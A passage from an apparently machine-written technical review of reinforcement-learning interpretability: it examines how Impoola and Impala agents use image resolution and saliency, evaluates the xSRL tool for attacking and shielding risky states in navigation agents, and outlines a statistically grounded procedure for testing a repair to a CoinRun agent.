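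Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. On unseen levels, the best Impoola agent scored 0.674 at a resolution of 112 × 112, and the best Impala agent scored 0.527 at 80 × 80. Impoola's score was 28% higher, but the agents differed in both design and resolution. The best Impoola agent also scored about 18% higher than the standard Impoola agent at 64 × 64, but it had a wider network as well as a higher resolution.

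The scores, from five training runs per game, show that Impoola makes better use of extra resolution in these games when trained with PPO. The gains were largest where the agent has to see small or distant objects, as in Starpilot, where a spacecraft dodges and shoots at fast-moving targets. Training at 112 × 112 took about 2.7 times as long as at 64 × 64.

To explain the difference, Trumpp and colleagues computed gradient saliency on Starpilot and measured the share of pixels with saliency below a fixed threshold. This share rose from about 0.72 at 64 × 64 to 0.82 at 112 × 112 for Impoola's policy, but hardly changed for Impala's on unseen levels. Impoola's maps concentrated on the agent, enemies and projectiles. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that higher resolution lets the policy focus more precisely on these objects.

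Geometry could explain part of the change. Suppose the salient pixels are mostly outlines one pixel wide. A finer image makes the outlines thinner relative to the screen, so their share would fall from 28% to 28% × 64/112 = 16%, close to the observed 18%. The flat result for Impala is some evidence against this explanation, but only if its salient pixels were also mostly outlines.

Other experiments in the paper support different explanations. Narrowing the layer after Impala's feature map lowered its training scores but raised its scores on new levels, which suggests that limiting the network's capacity reduces overfitting. Making Impala deeper helped even more. Impala also had more dormant neurons, units that stay almost inactive. More focused saliency might therefore result from better learning rather than cause it. Comparing all 16 games would show whether saliency becomes more focused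 in those where the score rises most. Blurring Starpilot's background would test whether the high-resolution policy depends on it less.

### Finding and patching risky states

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding a policy's weaknesses, attacking them and patching them. The tool trains two estimators for a finished policy rather than scoring features. $Q_{\text{task}}$ predicts future reward, and $Q_{\text{risk}}$ predicts the future cost of breaking safety rules. Together they provide the local explanation of a single decision. The global explanation is a graph that groups similar states, connects the groups by the agent's actions, and shows the average reward and risk estimates for each group.

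A developer uses the graph to find states where $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is high, then forces the agent to take harmful actions there and compares the graphs before and during the attack. The patch is a *shield* that replaces the agent's action with one from a separate safety policy whenever $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ exceeds a threshold, so the original policy doesn't need retraining.

The main test was a navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attack at half of the high-risk states reduced the time the unpatched agent acted safely by about 72%. With a safety policy called AdvExRL, the attack had little effect on safety or progress towards the goal.

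The same risk estimator determines which states to attack and when the shield activates. If it underestimates the danger in some state, the attack skips that state and the shield may not activate there either. Attacking randomly chosen states as well would make the test less dependent on the estimator.

The graphs also described the patched agents poorly. They predicted 63.4% of the original agent's actions, but only 32–34% of the three safer agents' actions. Shefin and colleagues say the error in the risk estimates was below 33.5%, but that is true only for the agent with the AdvExRL patch. For the other four agents, including the original one with and without an attack, the error ranged from 43% to 63%.

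In a user study, 270 people each received the local explanation, the global graph or both. They answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed, then picked the safer of two agents.

| Explanation | Correct about unpatched agents | Correct about safer agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Global only | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
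| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph. Adding the local estimates made no difference for unpatched agents, which are the ones a developer would be debugging. The participants were students and online volunteers who also watched videos of the agents, and none of them had to find or repair a fault. The study therefore shows that a graph helps people understand an agent's behaviour, but not that xSRL helps developers patch an agent.

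### Justifying a change

None of these studies takes a fault that an attribution revealed in a working policy all the way to a tested repair. CoinRun's hidden buzzsaws provide a constructed example. Suppose a developer gives the agent a memory so that it can avoid a buzzsaw after an enemy has passed in front of it. Four steps would justify the change:

1. State the fault as something countable, such as "the agent hits buzzsaws that were visible within the last 20 frames but are now hidden." As with claims about saliency maps, "it doesn't understand buzzsaws" is too vague to refute.
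2. Write down the expected effect before making the change. Here, collisions with recently hidden buzzsaws should fall by at least half, while collisions with visible ones should stay about the same.
3. Run the old and new policies on the same fresh levels, which the developer used neither for training nor for finding the fault. If the change involved extra training, include an agent that trained for just as long without a memory, as in the constructed cart-pole repair.
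4. Check for new faults by counting every type of failure separately, as Hilton and colleagues did. A higher overall completion rate could hide a rise in collisions with enemies.

Checking whether a repair has reduced a rare fault takes many test levels. The original CoinRun agent hit buzzsaws in 0.37% of levels, or 37 in 10,000. A repair that halved this rate would leave about 18 collisions in 10,000 levels, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. In 1,000 levels, the developer would expect about 4 collisions before the repair and 2 after it, which is too few to tell whether the repair worked.

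By the same arithmetic, a new kind of failure that never appears in 1,000 levels could still have a true rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), almost the original rate of buzzsaw collisions. The developer can improve the chance of finding such failures by generating levels with more of the situations the change is likely to affect, such as several enemies crossing in front of one buzzsaw.
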